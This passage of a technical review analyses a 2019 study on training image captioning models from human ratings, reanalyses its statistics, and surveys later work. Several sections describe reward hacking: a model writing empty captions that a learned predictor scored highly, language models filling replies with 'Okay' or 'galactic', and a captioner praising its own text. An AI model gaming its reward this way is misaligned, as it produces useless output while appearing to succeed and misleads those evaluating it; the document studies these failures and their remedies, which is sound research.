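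Cao and colleagues nevertheless consider such importance weights impractical for large language models. The variance of a product of word-by-word ratios typically grows exponentially with the length of the text, and a language model's answer may be thousands of words long. They turned to updates with a drift penalty and a baseline equal to the average penalised reward of several outputs for the same prompt. These updates can leave the best model unchanged without importance weights.

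Length causes a milder problem in OffPG. A probability can't exceed 1 and $q$ is about $1/k$, so no rated caption can have a weight much above $k$, which is usually four or five. But the weights can become so small that a rated caption hardly affects the model.

### From the starting model to OffPG

Seo and colleagues trained in two stages. First they built the starting model by maximum likelihood on the 3.3 million image-caption pairs in Conceptual Captions. Its design came from *Decoupled Box Proposal and Featurization with Ultrafine-Grained Semantic Labels Improve Image Captioning* (Changpinyo, Pang and colleagues, 2019). That design had the best score for a single model in Google's public captioning contest at the time, so any improvement from the ratings would be an improvement on a strong model. It is a Transformer with six layers that process the picture and six that write the caption.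 Its input is a numerical summary of the whole picture, similar summaries of 16 regions, and the names of objects that Google's image software recognised.

This stage took three million training steps, each with a batch of 4,096 examples, or about 3,700 passes through the dataset. Changpinyo and colleagues had needed about four days to run two million steps of the same size on 32 cores of Google's specialised chips. At that speed, three million steps would take about six days.

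In the second stage, the team continued training the same model with two gradients at once:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J_{PG}(\theta; D_{CR}) + \nabla_\theta J_{MLE}(\theta; D_{IC})$$

$J_{PG}$ is the expected rating. They estimated its gradient from the caption ratings $D_{CR}$, using importance weights. $J_{MLE}$ is the average log-probability of the captions in the ordinary captioning dataset $D_{IC}$. $\alpha$ sets how strongly the ratings count relative to the ordinary captions. Half of each batch came from each dataset, and the program drew one caption for every rated picture in the batch.

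Seo and colleagues kept the maximum likelihood term to prevent overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and gets worse on everything else. The danger was real because they had so few rated pictures. At 4.5 captions each, 130,000 rated captions cover about 29,000 pictures, compared with 3.3 million in Conceptual Captions. With equal halves in every batch, each rated picture comes up about 115 times as often as each ordinary one. (The study's abstract puts the ratings at "several orders of magnitude" fewer than the training captions, but by its own figures there was one rated caption for about every 25 ordinary ones.)

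The worked example also suggests why $\alpha$ needs tuning. In maximum likelihood training, every human-written caption has a coefficient of 1. The largest coefficient in the example was 0.003, over 300 times smaller, so with $\alpha = 1$ the ratings might hardly have changed the model. Seo and colleagues tried several values, including 100, but do not report which they used for the final model.

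For $b$ they used the average of all ratings in the dataset, a fixed value that requires no new ratings. They could not use the baseline that had worked so well for Rennie and colleagues, the score of the model's own greedy caption, because that caption usually has no human rating.

A training step takes about as long as in maximum likelihood training. Writing a new caption is slow because the model has to finish each word before it can compute the next. A caption from the stored list is already complete, so a Transformer can process all its words in parallel, just as it does with human-written captions. The importance weight needs only the word probabilities that the model computes anyway. The only extra work is drawing the captions and multiplying each caption's gradient by the importance weight and by the rating minus $b$.

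## Did people prefer the new captions on images never rated before?

People preferred OffPG's captions to the starting model's, slightly when they judged each caption alone and more clearly when they compared the two directly. Seo and colleagues ran both tests on T2, a set of 1,000 photographs from a captioning contest that Google held in 2019. T2 and the rated photographs come from separate parts of the Open Images collection, so they have no pictures in common. The judges were different people from the volunteers who had supplied the training ratings.

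A test on 1,000 pictures was large for its time. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined 117 human comparisons of language systems from a 2019 conference and found that 69% used 100 items or fewer.

The contest had also shown why the CIDEr formula could not replace human judges. Luo, Vered and colleagues describe their two entries in *The winning challenge entry*. The system that ranked first on CIDEr, with 1.04, ranked only fourth with human raters, while the one that ranked second on CIDEr, with 0.99, was the raters' first choice.

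Seo and colleagues compared the starting model with four further-trained versions of it. Two were OffPG and OnPG. To fine-tune the other two, the team added well-rated captions to Conceptual Captions as if people had written them, and continued maximum likelihood training for a million steps. One was trained with the roughly 72,000 captions rated above 0.5, and the other with the roughly 51,000 rated above 0.7. Every model wrote one caption per photograph, using beam search with five partial sentences.

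### One caption alone, then two side by side

In the single-caption test, six people saw each picture with its caption and answered the same yes-or-no question that volunteers had answered for the training ratings. The average goodness score is the share of yes answers among all 6,000 votes for a model. The majority score, which the contest leaderboard also used, is the share of captions that most raters called good. The study gives no rule for three-to-three ties.

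In the side-by-side test, three professional raters saw each picture with two unlabelled captions in random order, one of them always from the starting model. They answered three questions:

- Informativeness: which caption gives more useful information to a person who cannot see the image?
- Correctness: which caption has fewer mistakes?
- Fluency: which caption has better language?

A rater could call the new caption much better (+1), slightly better (+0.5), equal (0), slightly worse (−0.5) or much worse (−1). The table shows the average score multiplied by 100, so 0 means no preference.

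| Measure | Starting model | Fine-tuned, ratings above 0.5 | Fine-tuned, ratings above 0.7 | OffPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average goodness (%) | 66.23 | 66.68 | 65.83 | 68.42 |
| Majority score (%) | 66.30 | 66.50 | 65.20 | 69.70 |
| Informativeness | – | +1.78 | +0.70 | +7.45 |
| Correctness | – | +0.18 | +0.68 | +5.90 |
| Fluency | – | +0.10 | +0.23 | +1.69 |

OnPG, which learned from predicted ratings, showed no clear gain on any of these measures.

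OffPG's captions received about 131 more yes votes out of 6,000, and 34 more captions out of 1,000 had a majority in favour. An informativeness score of +7.45 would result if raters found the new caption slightly better in 15% of comparisons and equal in the rest. The real answers were more mixed. On correctness, many of OffPG's captions received the full +1, and others were rated worse than the starting model's.

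Seo and colleagues noticed that OffPG often removed details that the picture did not support. Where the starting model had written "half marathon", OffPG wrote "person running in a race". It also dropped the claim that some flowers were among the most beautiful in the world. OffPG gained most on informativeness, which suggests that it did not improve just by making captions vaguer. Vague captions would do well on correctness, but raters would probably have found them less informative.

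### Why did the well-rated captions alone change so little?

More than half of each fine-tuned model's captions were identical to the starting model's, compared with under 16% of OffPG's. Raters found no difference in correctness for over 75% of the fine-tuned models' captions.

Seo and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of negative examples. Maximum likelihood training can only make a caption more probable, so they had to leave out every badly rated caption and lost the information about which mistakes to avoid. They add that training on the well-rated captions mostly reinforced what the model already did, because those captions came from similar models, trained on the same data, that already gave them high probability.

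The explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed several things at once. The added captions made up only about 2% of the fine-tuning data, while rated captions filled half of every OffPG batch. The fine-tuned models may have changed little simply because they rarely trained on the added captions. OffPG also used importance weights and a separate setting, $\alpha$, for how strongly the ratings influenced training.

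A fairer comparison would keep OffPG's batches and weights and remove only the captions rated below the baseline $b$. If the gain disappeared, the low ratings must have produced it. But the gain might remain, since Pang and He's GOLD improved text generators with similar weights and no bad examples.

### How much of the gain could be chance?

Seo and colleagues give a plus-or-minus figure beside each score, which they call a confidence interval from bootstrap resampling. Bootstrapping means repeatedly drawing new samples from the collected results, with repeats allowed, and recording how much the average varies. The figures are about 0.61 percentage points for average goodness and 1.49 for the majority score.

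These are the values of a single standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an average. For yes-or-no results, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

where $s$ is the score and $n$ the number of independent results. The starting model's average goodness, with $s = 0.6623$ and $n = 6{,}000$, gives 0.61 points. Its majority score, with $s = 0.663$ and $n = 1{,}000$, gives 1.49. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Anyone who reads the printed figures as 95% intervals will therefore think the scores about twice as precise as they are.

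The paper also contains a misprint. It gives OffPG's gain in average goodness as 3.19 points, but 68.42 minus 66.23 is 2.19. The table's caption calls the gains "relative improvements", but a relative gain would be 3.3%, and the other entries in the column are plain differences. Either the gain should be 2.19 or OffPG's score should be 69.42. The calculations below use 2.19.

To compare two models, one first combines their standard errors. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

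$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

The gain of 3.40 points in the majority score has a standard error of 2.09 and a 95% interval from −0.7 to 7.5. This interval includes zero, so the gain is weak evidence by itself. The gain in average goodness has a standard error of 0.86 and a 95% interval from 0.5 to 3.9, which excludes zero.

But the second calculation treats all 6,000 votes as independent, and six votes on one caption are not. If a caption names the wrong animal, most of the six will probably reject it. Miller warns against pooling repeated results in this way. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two people's votes on the same caption. The standard error then grows by a factor of

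$$\sqrt{1 + 5\rho}$$

because each vote has five companions. Suppose that 90% of people would accept one half of the captions and 42% would accept the other half. Then $\rho$ is about 0.26, the factor is about 1.5, and the interval for the average gain includes zero again. Any $\rho$ above about 0.14 has this effect.

Pairing works in the other direction. Both models captioned the same pictures, and a confusing photograph probably lowers both scores. This shared difficulty cancels when one subtracts one model's score from the other's picture by picture. With $r$ as the correlation between the two models' scores on the same picture, Miller's formula becomes

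$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

The table shows what different assumptions do to the two gains. The correlations are illustrative, because the study published neither of them.

| Gain | ρ between votes | r between models | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average goodness, 2.19 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.5 to 3.9 |
| Average goodness, 2.19 | 0.26 | 0 | 1.29 | −0.3 to 4.7 |
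| Average goodness, 2.19 | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.4 to 4.0 |
| Majority score, 3.40 | not needed | 0 | 2.09 | −0.7 to 7.5 |
| Majority score, 3.40 | not needed | 0.5 | 1.48 | 0.5 to 6.3 |

The majority score needs no correction for $\rho$ because it has only one result per caption. An $r$ of a little over 0.3 seems quite possible and would be enough to move both gains clear of zero. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers can let tests of language models detect differences several times smaller. Anyone with the original votes could check in minutes whether the gains are clear of zero.

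The test, with 1,000 pictures, was also small for a gain of this size. Miller's formula for planning experiments gives about 2,950 pictures for an 80% chance of detecting a 3.4-point gain in the majority score without pairing, or about 1,480 with pairing and an $r$ of 0.5.

### The side-by-side result is stronger

The side-by-side test is paired, because each rater compares two captions of the same image. The reported errors are 1.06 for informativeness, 0.80 for correctness and 0.31 for fluency. If these too are single standard errors, OffPG's gains are 7.0, 7.4 and 5.5 standard errors above zero.

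Here too, votes on the same picture may be correlated. In the worst case, the three raters always agree, so 3,000 answers hold only as much information as 1,000. The true standard errors would then be larger by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.7, but all three gains would still be more than three standard errors from zero. Chance in the selection of pictures is therefore unlikely to explain the preference for OffPG.

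Chance in the choice of raters is harder to rule out. The study reports that three people judged each comparison, but not how many people took part overall. The same three people might have judged every comparison. If one of them preferred short captions, that preference would affect the judgments on all 1,000 pictures, and adding more pictures wouldn't reduce its effect.

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured how serious this can be. They simulated ratings of text summaries from equally good systems, with 100 documents and three judgements per summary. Standard tests should produce a false positive in 5% of such trials, but they produced one in about 40% when the same three people judged every summary.

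As an invented example, suppose that only three people took part and that their average informativeness scores for OffPG were +3.45, +7.45 and +11.45. All three would prefer OffPG and the mean would match the published +7.45, but the 95% interval for raters in general would run from about −2.5 to +17.4. With thirty raters and the same spread, it would be roughly +6 to +9.

More recent work found the same problem with larger groups. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used 350 conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. They simulated a comparison between two models, one slightly worse, with 5,000 ratings. On a measure of accuracy, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equal) was 0.019 when they ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when they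 accounted for it.

The answers to the three side-by-side questions aren't independent confirmations either, because the same people presumably answered all three about the same captions, and a mistake in a caption also makes it less useful to someone who can't see the picture. Still, the side-by-side test supports the claimed improvement much better than the yes-or-no test does, and a rater pool of even moderate size would make it convincing.

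The choice of $\alpha$ might also have inflated the scores slightly. Seo and colleagues tried different values on 200 of the 1,000 test pictures, and they do not say how they chose the final one. If they picked the best of five equally good settings on those pictures, luck would raise the informativeness score by up to about 2.8 points on the 200 pictures and about 0.6 points on the whole set, which is small compared with the gain of 7.45.

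### New pictures, new people and new questions

According to the study's abstract, the model learned to generalise the raters' judgements to unseen images, with different judges and a different evaluation procedure. The two tests support some parts of this claim more strongly than others.

Both tests used new pictures and new people. The single-caption test kept the question from the training data, so it measures whether training raised the rating it was meant to raise. A model that had only learned the quirks of that question could also have done well. The side-by-side test guards against this because its three questions don't appear in the training data. A single rating of general goodness evidently contained some information about usefulness, mistakes and language.

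The test images came from Open Images, as did the roughly 29,000 pictures used to train OffPG. The starting model had learned from the web images in Conceptual Captions, so part of OffPG's gain may come from getting used to Open Images photographs rather than from the ratings. The fine-tuned models also saw rated pictures, but too few to serve as a good control. A test on photographs from another source would separate the two effects.

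Seo and colleagues also used only one model design, a Transformer much like those that generated the rated captions, so the study doesn't show whether a different kind of model would gain as much.

The published results also don't show how much luck in training contributed. Training the same model twice with the data in a different order gives somewhat different models, and the published error estimates cover only the variation in the test. The team reports seeing the same tendency under various settings in internal experiments, which is reassuring, but gives no numbers. Raters who could see the picture judged what would help someone who could not, and the study did not involve people who rely on captions.

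The study also didn't compare OffPG with CIDEr training, only with maximum likelihood training, so it doesn't show that human ratings make a better reward than the formula they were meant to improve on. CIDEr training would have been a strong baseline. In the contest, human raters ranked first a system from Luo and colleagues that combined three models trained to raise CIDEr. The same group's entry with the higher CIDEr score had used a form of maximum likelihood training.

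### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No one appears to have published a replication of the study or built a later captioning system that uses the same method. Levinboim and colleagues mention the study as one use of their ratings. *Improving Image Captioning by Mimicking Human Reformulation Feedback at Inference-time* (2025) lists it among earlier attempts to train on human feedback, but takes a different approach.

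Other researchers have used parts of the idea. *Partial Off-Policy Learning* (2021) trains a captioning model partly on captions from an earlier version of the model, with a reward computed from CIDEr. *Enhancing Image Caption Generation Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) collects human scores from −1 to +1, but uses them to train a second model that rates new captions.

The closest recent work is on video. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), people score captions from 1 to 5, and the researchers pair good responses with bad ones in a stored dataset. One of their training methods is direct preference optimisation, which makes the better response in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. They also train a model to score captions. Their models' own captions almost never received the lowest score, so the researchers generated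 deliberately bad ones for this training. *CapRL++* (2026) uses question answering instead of human ratings as its reward.

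## Why did a learned predictor of ratings fail as a reward?

OnPG, the on-policy model in the 2019 study, learned from predicted ratings. The predictor ranked ordinary captions fairly well but gave very high scores to some worthless ones. Training moved OnPG towards whatever scored highest, including text unlike anything the volunteers had rated.

### A predictor in place of the raters

Sharma and colleagues first trained the predictor on the stored ratings. They adjusted its parameters $\phi$ to minimise the average squared difference between the predicted rating $\tilde r_\phi$ and the human rating $r$:

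$$\min_\phi \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(I,c)} \big(\tilde r_\phi(c|I) - r(c|I)\big)^2$$

The predictor received the same kinds of picture summaries and object names as the captioning model. It also received the caption as a list of numbers produced by BERT, a pretrained language model from Google. The team kept BERT and the image networks fixed and trained only the layers that combined their outputs. On test captions, the predictor came close to the rank correlation of about 0.52 that Levinboim and colleagues had reported for their predictor.

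The captioning model then wrote captions, the predictor scored them, and the team applied the ordinary policy gradient with the predicted ratings in place of human ones. For $b$, they used a moving average of the predicted ratings. The advantage of this method is that every caption gets a reward, whereas OffPG learns nothing from a caption outside the stored list.

However, the predictor added 65% more parameters and more than doubled the memory needed to compute gradients, so the team cut the batch to a quarter of its usual size. The captioning model also had to write each caption word by word before the predictor could score it, and OnPG took over ten times as long as the other models to process the same number of examples.

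### From no gain to no caption

On 1,000 new pictures, raters called an average of 65.97% of OnPG's captions good, compared with 66.23% for the starting model. OnPG's majority score was 66.40%, compared with 66.30%. In the side-by-side test, OnPG scored −0.33 for informativeness, −0.35 for correctness and +0.08 for fluency. If the published error of 0.90 for informativeness is a single standard error, the 95% interval runs from about −2.1 to +1.4, which would make a gain like OffPG's very unlikely.

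Sharma and colleagues also varied $\alpha$, the weight of the reward relative to ordinary maximum likelihood training, and compared the results on 200 pictures. With a very small $\alpha$, neither reinforced model changed much. Larger values improved OffPG and made OnPG worse. At $\alpha = 100$, OnPG wrote the same caption for every picture, either an empty string or a single full stop. The predictor scored these above 0.9, compared with an average of 0.66 from people for the starting model's captions.

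The team added hand-written rules to block such failures. They report that OnPG would still have suffered from the predictor's errors elsewhere among the enormous number of possible captions.

### A similar predictor works well as a filter

Levinboim and colleagues built their predictor to hide bad captions from users, and it did this well even on pictures from a new source. They tested it on 2,700 images from outside Open Images, the source of the rated photographs. Three trained raters judged each caption for correctness and helpfulness to someone who could not see the picture. A caption counted as good if most raters found it at least partly correct and most found it at least somewhat helpful.

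The comparison model measured only how well a caption matched a picture. Levinboim and colleagues had trained it to pick out a picture's own caption from a batch of 256, which it did 62% of the time. They then trained the same model further on the stored ratings to get their best predictor.

| Measure | Matching only | With stored ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.76 | 0.84 |
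| Good captions kept when 80% of those shown are good | 21% | 71% |

A precision-recall curve shows, for each cutoff, what share of the displayed captions are good and what share of the good captions are displayed. A perfect ranking has an area of 1 under the curve. The second row matters more to a product because, at the same level of quality, the predictor let through more than three times as many good captions.

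This network was separate from OnPG's predictor, but both learned from the same kind of ratings and were about equally accurate. A model could therefore learn something from the stored ratings that applied to new pictures. The difficulty arose when the predictor's scores became a training target.

### Why good ranking is not enough

A filter chooses among a few captions that a captioning model has already written. Suppose it has ten captions whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the predictor's errors vary independently by the same amount. On average, the highest predicted rating will be about 0.44 above the mean. Half of that lead is prediction error and half is a real difference in quality, so the user still gets a caption about 0.22 better than average.

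The predictor works as a filter because its errors on ordinary captions are no larger than the real differences between them. But it gave an empty caption over 0.9, and people would presumably rate one near zero, so the error there may be almost the whole scale. This error doesn't affect a filter if no captioning model writes empty captions. A policy gradient can make empty captions common after the model has written only a few, because each high score makes the model more likely to write another.

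The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern. At first, a higher predicted reward usually goes with better output. Strong optimisation then moves the model towards outputs that were rare in the predictor's training data, where the predictor's scores are unreliable. The correlation of 0.52 on held-out captions does not measure how well the predictor scores such outputs, because those captions come from the same older models as the training captions.

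Sharma and colleagues don't explain why an empty string scored so high. The predictor may have learned from the low ratings to detect details that conflict with the picture, and an empty caption has none.

### Was the predictor the only cause?

Sharma and colleagues blamed the collapse on the predictor's poor generalisation, though they acknowledged that their conclusion "may not be definitive". Their explanation is convincing but incomplete, because $\alpha$ also mattered. A larger $\alpha$ strengthens the reward and so reduces the relative influence of human-written captions on the model.

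A simplified model shows how the two causes combine. Suppose a captioning model can write either an ordinary caption, with a predicted rating of 0.66, or an empty one, with a predicted rating of 0.92. Let $p$ be the probability of the empty caption. The reward raises the log-odds of an empty caption at a rate of $0.26\,\alpha\,p(1-p)$, where 0.26 is the difference between the predicted ratings. Maximum likelihood training, whose captions are never empty, lowers the log-odds at a rate of $p$. The two balance when

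$$p = 1 - \frac{1}{0.26\,\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is below about 3.8, no such balance exists and empty captions die out.

| α | Share of empty captions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 100 | 96% |

The exact values mean little for a real network, but the example shows that this collapse needs both a wrong prediction and a large $\alpha$. If the predictor had given the empty caption its proper score of 0, both forces would have made that caption less likely, and no value of $\alpha$ would have made it common. Beam search could make the collapse worse because it looks for the single most probable caption. The probability of ordinary captions is spread across many different sentences, so an empty caption could be the most probable one even with a small share of the total.

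The same $\alpha$ also doesn't affect OnPG and OffPG equally. OffPG's importance weights scale its updates by the probability the current model gives the rated captions. In the earlier cat photograph example, which used invented probabilities, the three rated captions had a combined probability of only 0.0055. OnPG's reward applies to every caption the model writes. A value of 100 may therefore have been moderate for OffPG and extreme for OnPG, which makes the contrast between them at high $\alpha$ less informative than it looks.

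However, this can't explain why OnPG failed to improve at lower values. Small gains might have gone undetected there, since a test on 200 pictures has errors more than twice as large as one on 1,000. OnPG may also have had less training because its batches were a quarter of the size, but the study doesn't report how many steps it took.

The predictor also stayed fixed while the captioning model trained. Sharma and colleagues compared the collapse to one that occurs in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces examples and another learns to tell them from real ones. The second network keeps learning, so it can correct its mistakes as the first one exploits them. OnPG's predictor couldn't learn that empty captions were bad, however many the captioning model wrote.

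Running OffPG with predicted ratings for the stored captions, instead of the true ones, would have helped to separate the causes. If the gain had survived, the predictor's errors on ordinary captions would have been harmless, and its errors on unfamiliar text would have been the likely cause of the failure. Without this test, the study shows only that one frozen predictor failed in one set-up. Predictors of translation ratings have worked as rewards, so the failure is not universal.

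### Would a penalty for drifting have helped?

A common remedy subtracts a penalty when the model moves away from a reference model, usually the one from which training began. For one picture, the objective that Wang and colleagues give for language models becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_\theta}\big[\tilde r_\phi(c|I)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{start}}\big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new caption probabilities are from the original ones, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best model under this objective multiplies each caption's original probability by $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

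Suppose the starting model writes an empty caption once in a million times, and the predicted ratings are again 0.92 and 0.66. With $\beta = 0.05$, the advantage of 0.26 multiplies the odds of an empty caption by $e^{5.2}$, or about 180, so empty captions remain very rare. With $\beta = 0.01$, the factor is $e^{26}$, or about 200 billion, and nearly every caption is empty. A strong enough penalty can prevent this collapse, but it also limits how much the model can improve.

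OnPG's maximum likelihood term had a similar role, though it kept the model close to human-written captions instead of the starting model. At low $\alpha$ it presumably prevented the collapse, but people still didn't prefer the captions.

Evidence from language models also suggests that limiting drift is not enough. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing, using rewards from models that had learned which of two responses people preferred. The training already included a Kullback-Leibler term to limit drift, but the predicted reward kept rising while scores on outside benchmarks rose and then fell. Baldo and colleagues treated this divergence as the sign of reward hacking, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did in their 2022 work on over-optimisation.

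The counselling score peaked at 3.69 and had fallen to 3.37 after 200 training steps. The writing score fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By then about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic". The texts were fluent, unlike OnPG's empty captions, so a check for malformed output wouldn't have caught the problem. Baldo and colleagues didn't repeat the training without the Kullback-Leibler term, so their result doesn't show how much worse the outcome might have been without it.

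### Fresh ratings and bad examples

Collecting new human ratings during training would address OnPG's problem more directly. If people periodically rated a sample of the model's latest captions, they would reject the first empty ones, and the team could retrain the predictor before such captions became common. But this would give up the main saving of the 2019 study, which trained on ratings that already existed.

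There is some indirect evidence that more ratings help. *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (Hegde, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward predictor on pairs of audio captions for which people had chosen the better one. With 1,178 pairs, the resulting captioning model won 43.55% of human comparisons against the original model. With 2,422 pairs, it won 47.97%. But the extra pairs came from a second existing dataset, so the study did not test ratings collected during training.

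Adding bad examples is easier. The OnPG team could have paired thousands of pictures with empty captions, lone full stops and scrambled sentences, and rated them all zero. The best evidence for this approach comes from image generation. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) found that existing reward models often missed duplicated limbs, distorted objects and similar faults. On 202 pairs of images, each with one good image and one faulty one, eight such models had accuracies between 39% and 68%, with ties counted as half right.

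Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled images to refine the instructions for a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. The model then judged whether an image contained such faults, and it reached 80% on the same test. When they added its score to a reward that predicted human preferences, realism on a separate benchmark rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. A few hundred bad examples can therefore help a great deal with a fault that researchers have already identified.

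Retraining a reward model against known exploits may not prevent new ones. Baldo and colleagues collected about 15,000 new pairs in which the worse response showed a habit that their model had exploited. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original pairs and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons hardly changed, at 78.6% compared with 78.5%, and in a new training run the model exploited mostly different habits. The new preferences came from automatic checks and the old reward model's scores, so fresh human judgements might have done better.

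The more successful method checked for new habits throughout training. Every five steps, a separate language model examined 32 recent responses and could propose a new penalty. A judge model then applied all the active penalties to each response. The final scores were 3.80 for counselling and 60.5 for writing, both above the best scores without penalties. Like fresh ratings, this feedback covers what the model writes now, but it comes from a model rather than people.

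### How later captioning models exploited their rewards

The audio system of Hegde and colleagues closely resembles OnPG. Its predictor also scored the captioning model's own captions, and training used the self-critical method of Rennie and colleagues. To teach the predictor about mismatches between captions and recordings, the team added pairs in which the worse caption belonged to an unrelated recording. The captioning model still learned to raise its reward by writing longer captions.

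The team countered this with a penalty for captions longer than an expected length $L_e$ of 13. For a caption of length $L$ above that limit, the penalty was

$$\alpha\left(1-\frac{L_e}{L}\right)(L-L_e)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the length penalty, which they set to 0.4 for the public recordings. A caption of length 15 loses about 0.11, and one of length 20 loses 0.98, almost the entire range of the reward.

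With this protection the system didn't collapse, but the human results were mixed. On the public recordings, people preferred the new captions in 48.0% of decided comparisons for ordinary clips and 53.9% for clips on which the original model did badly. The predictor had favoured them in 51.8% and 59.1%. On the company's own recordings, people preferred the new captions in 53.4% and 59.1%, while the predictor had favoured them in 64.5% and 69.9%. The predictor overstated the gain in all four cases. Each test had a few hundred comparisons or fewer, so only the human result for the company's difficult clips is clearly better than an even split.

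Recent image captioning systems usually take their reward from a large pretrained model instead of a predictor trained on ratings. They also write whole paragraphs, which leaves more room for false details and omissions.

One such reward counts how many questions about a picture another model can answer from the caption alone. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *CCCaption* that correctness fell late in training while this reward kept rising. The reward does not penalize false details that no question covers. In their tests, CapRL-3B, an earlier model trained this way, scored 66.9 for correctness, compared with 67.8 for the model it started from.

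Tang and colleagues added a second reward for correctness, in which a judge model splits the caption into claims and checks each one against the picture. On images containing text, this correctness reward alone reduced the share of questions answerable from the captions from 50.2% to 40.5%. With both rewards, the share rose to 55.3%, and correctness rose from 82.3 to 83.1.

A single overall score from a judge causes a different problem. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports that a captioning model rewarded with a judge's 0-to-10 ratings wrote shorter captions with fewer false claims but more omissions. Its average accuracy on a public test of details such as colours, numbers and positions fell from 69.5 to 65.8, or to 67.9 if the judge also saw a reference caption.

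*ClaimDiff-RL* instead has the judge list the differences between the new caption and a reference, check each one against the picture and count the errors by severity. This raised the average to 71.5. To prevent cheating, the reward also penalises repeated hedging such as "might be", and it is neutral when the judge finds no differences, so that an uninformative caption can't earn full marks.

*RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest modern parallel to OnPG's empty caption. A three-billion-parameter model, trained on a judge's overall score with a reference caption for comparison, stopped describing the image on most test pictures and praised its own text instead: "It is absolutely clear and detailed." A separate judge preferred its captions to the untrained model's only 7.8% of the time.

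Huang and colleagues replaced the overall score with a list of yes-or-no criteria for each picture. Five strong models describe the picture, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also writes criteria for things that most of the five mention but the captioning model missed. Each criterion has a weight of 1, 2 or 3. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the new caption meets, and praise adds nothing to it. A caption that meets criteria with weights 3 and 1 but misses one with weight 2 gets 4/6, or 0.67. Trained with these rewards, a model of the same size won 68.6% of comparisons with its untrained version.

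*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly what each part of a reward does. Its reward combines the share of a caption's claims that are correct, the caption's coverage of a reference caption, and a score for good language. A claim counts as correct only if it concerns something a person could point to in the picture. The language score counts only if the caption is between half and twice as long as the reference. The table shows the results of leaving out one part at a time.

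| Training reward | Correct and complete | Useful for answering questions | Preferred by a judge | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Full reward | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Without language score | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |
| Without the pointing rule | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 | 240 |
| Without the length rule | 39.0 | 71.6 | −32.5 | 81 |

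Without the language score, captions became almost three times as long as before training and the judge liked them less, although both other measures improved. Without the pointing rule, the model filled its captions with remarks about balance, harmony and calm. Without the length rule, it wrote less, probably to avoid mistakes. (The last row comes from a separate set of runs, in which the full reward scored −19.0 with the judge.)

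Nearly all these results depend on other models as judges, and the resulting scores can conflict even on whether training improved the captions. Tang and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both tested CapRL-3B with CapArena, a benchmark in which a judge model compares captions in pairs. CapRL-3B scored much higher than its starting model in the first test (17.6 against −6.9) but much lower in the second (−50.6 against −34.0). Human comparisons are therefore still needed to tell whether a new reward has improved the captions. Huang and colleagues ran one for their larger, seven-billion-parameter model, and the experts they recruited ranked it above all the baselines.

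## What does the off-policy update optimise, and where can it go wrong?

OffPG, the off-policy model of the 2019 study, learned only from real ratings, but its update raises the model's average rating as if every unrated caption had a rating of exactly $b$, the baseline. Sharma and colleagues do not describe the update this way, but this description follows from their formulas in a few lines.

### The rating that unrated captions receive

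The importance weights cancel the sampling probabilities, so the average update for one picture is the sum of $p_\theta(c|I)\,\big(r(c|I)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c|I)$ over all captions. Here $p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ is the same as $\nabla_\theta p_\theta$, and the terms for unrated captions are zero because their reward is $b$. Let $R$ be the set of rated captions for the picture. What remains is the gradient of

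$$F(\theta) = \sum_{c \in R} \big(r(c|I)-b\big)\,p_\theta(c|I)$$

Now suppose that people would give every caption outside $R$ a rating of $b$. The model's expected rating would then be

$$\sum_{c \in R} r(c|I)\,p_\theta(c|I) + b\Big(1-\sum_{c \in R} p_\theta(c|I)\Big) = b + F(\theta)$$

Since $b$ is a constant, raising $F$ and raising this expected rating are the same thing.

The earlier cat photograph example used three rated captions, invented model probabilities and $b = 0.5$. In that example, $F$ is −0.000875 and the implied expected rating is 0.4991. The rated captions have a combined probability of only 0.0055, so nearly all of the expected rating comes from the assumed 0.5.

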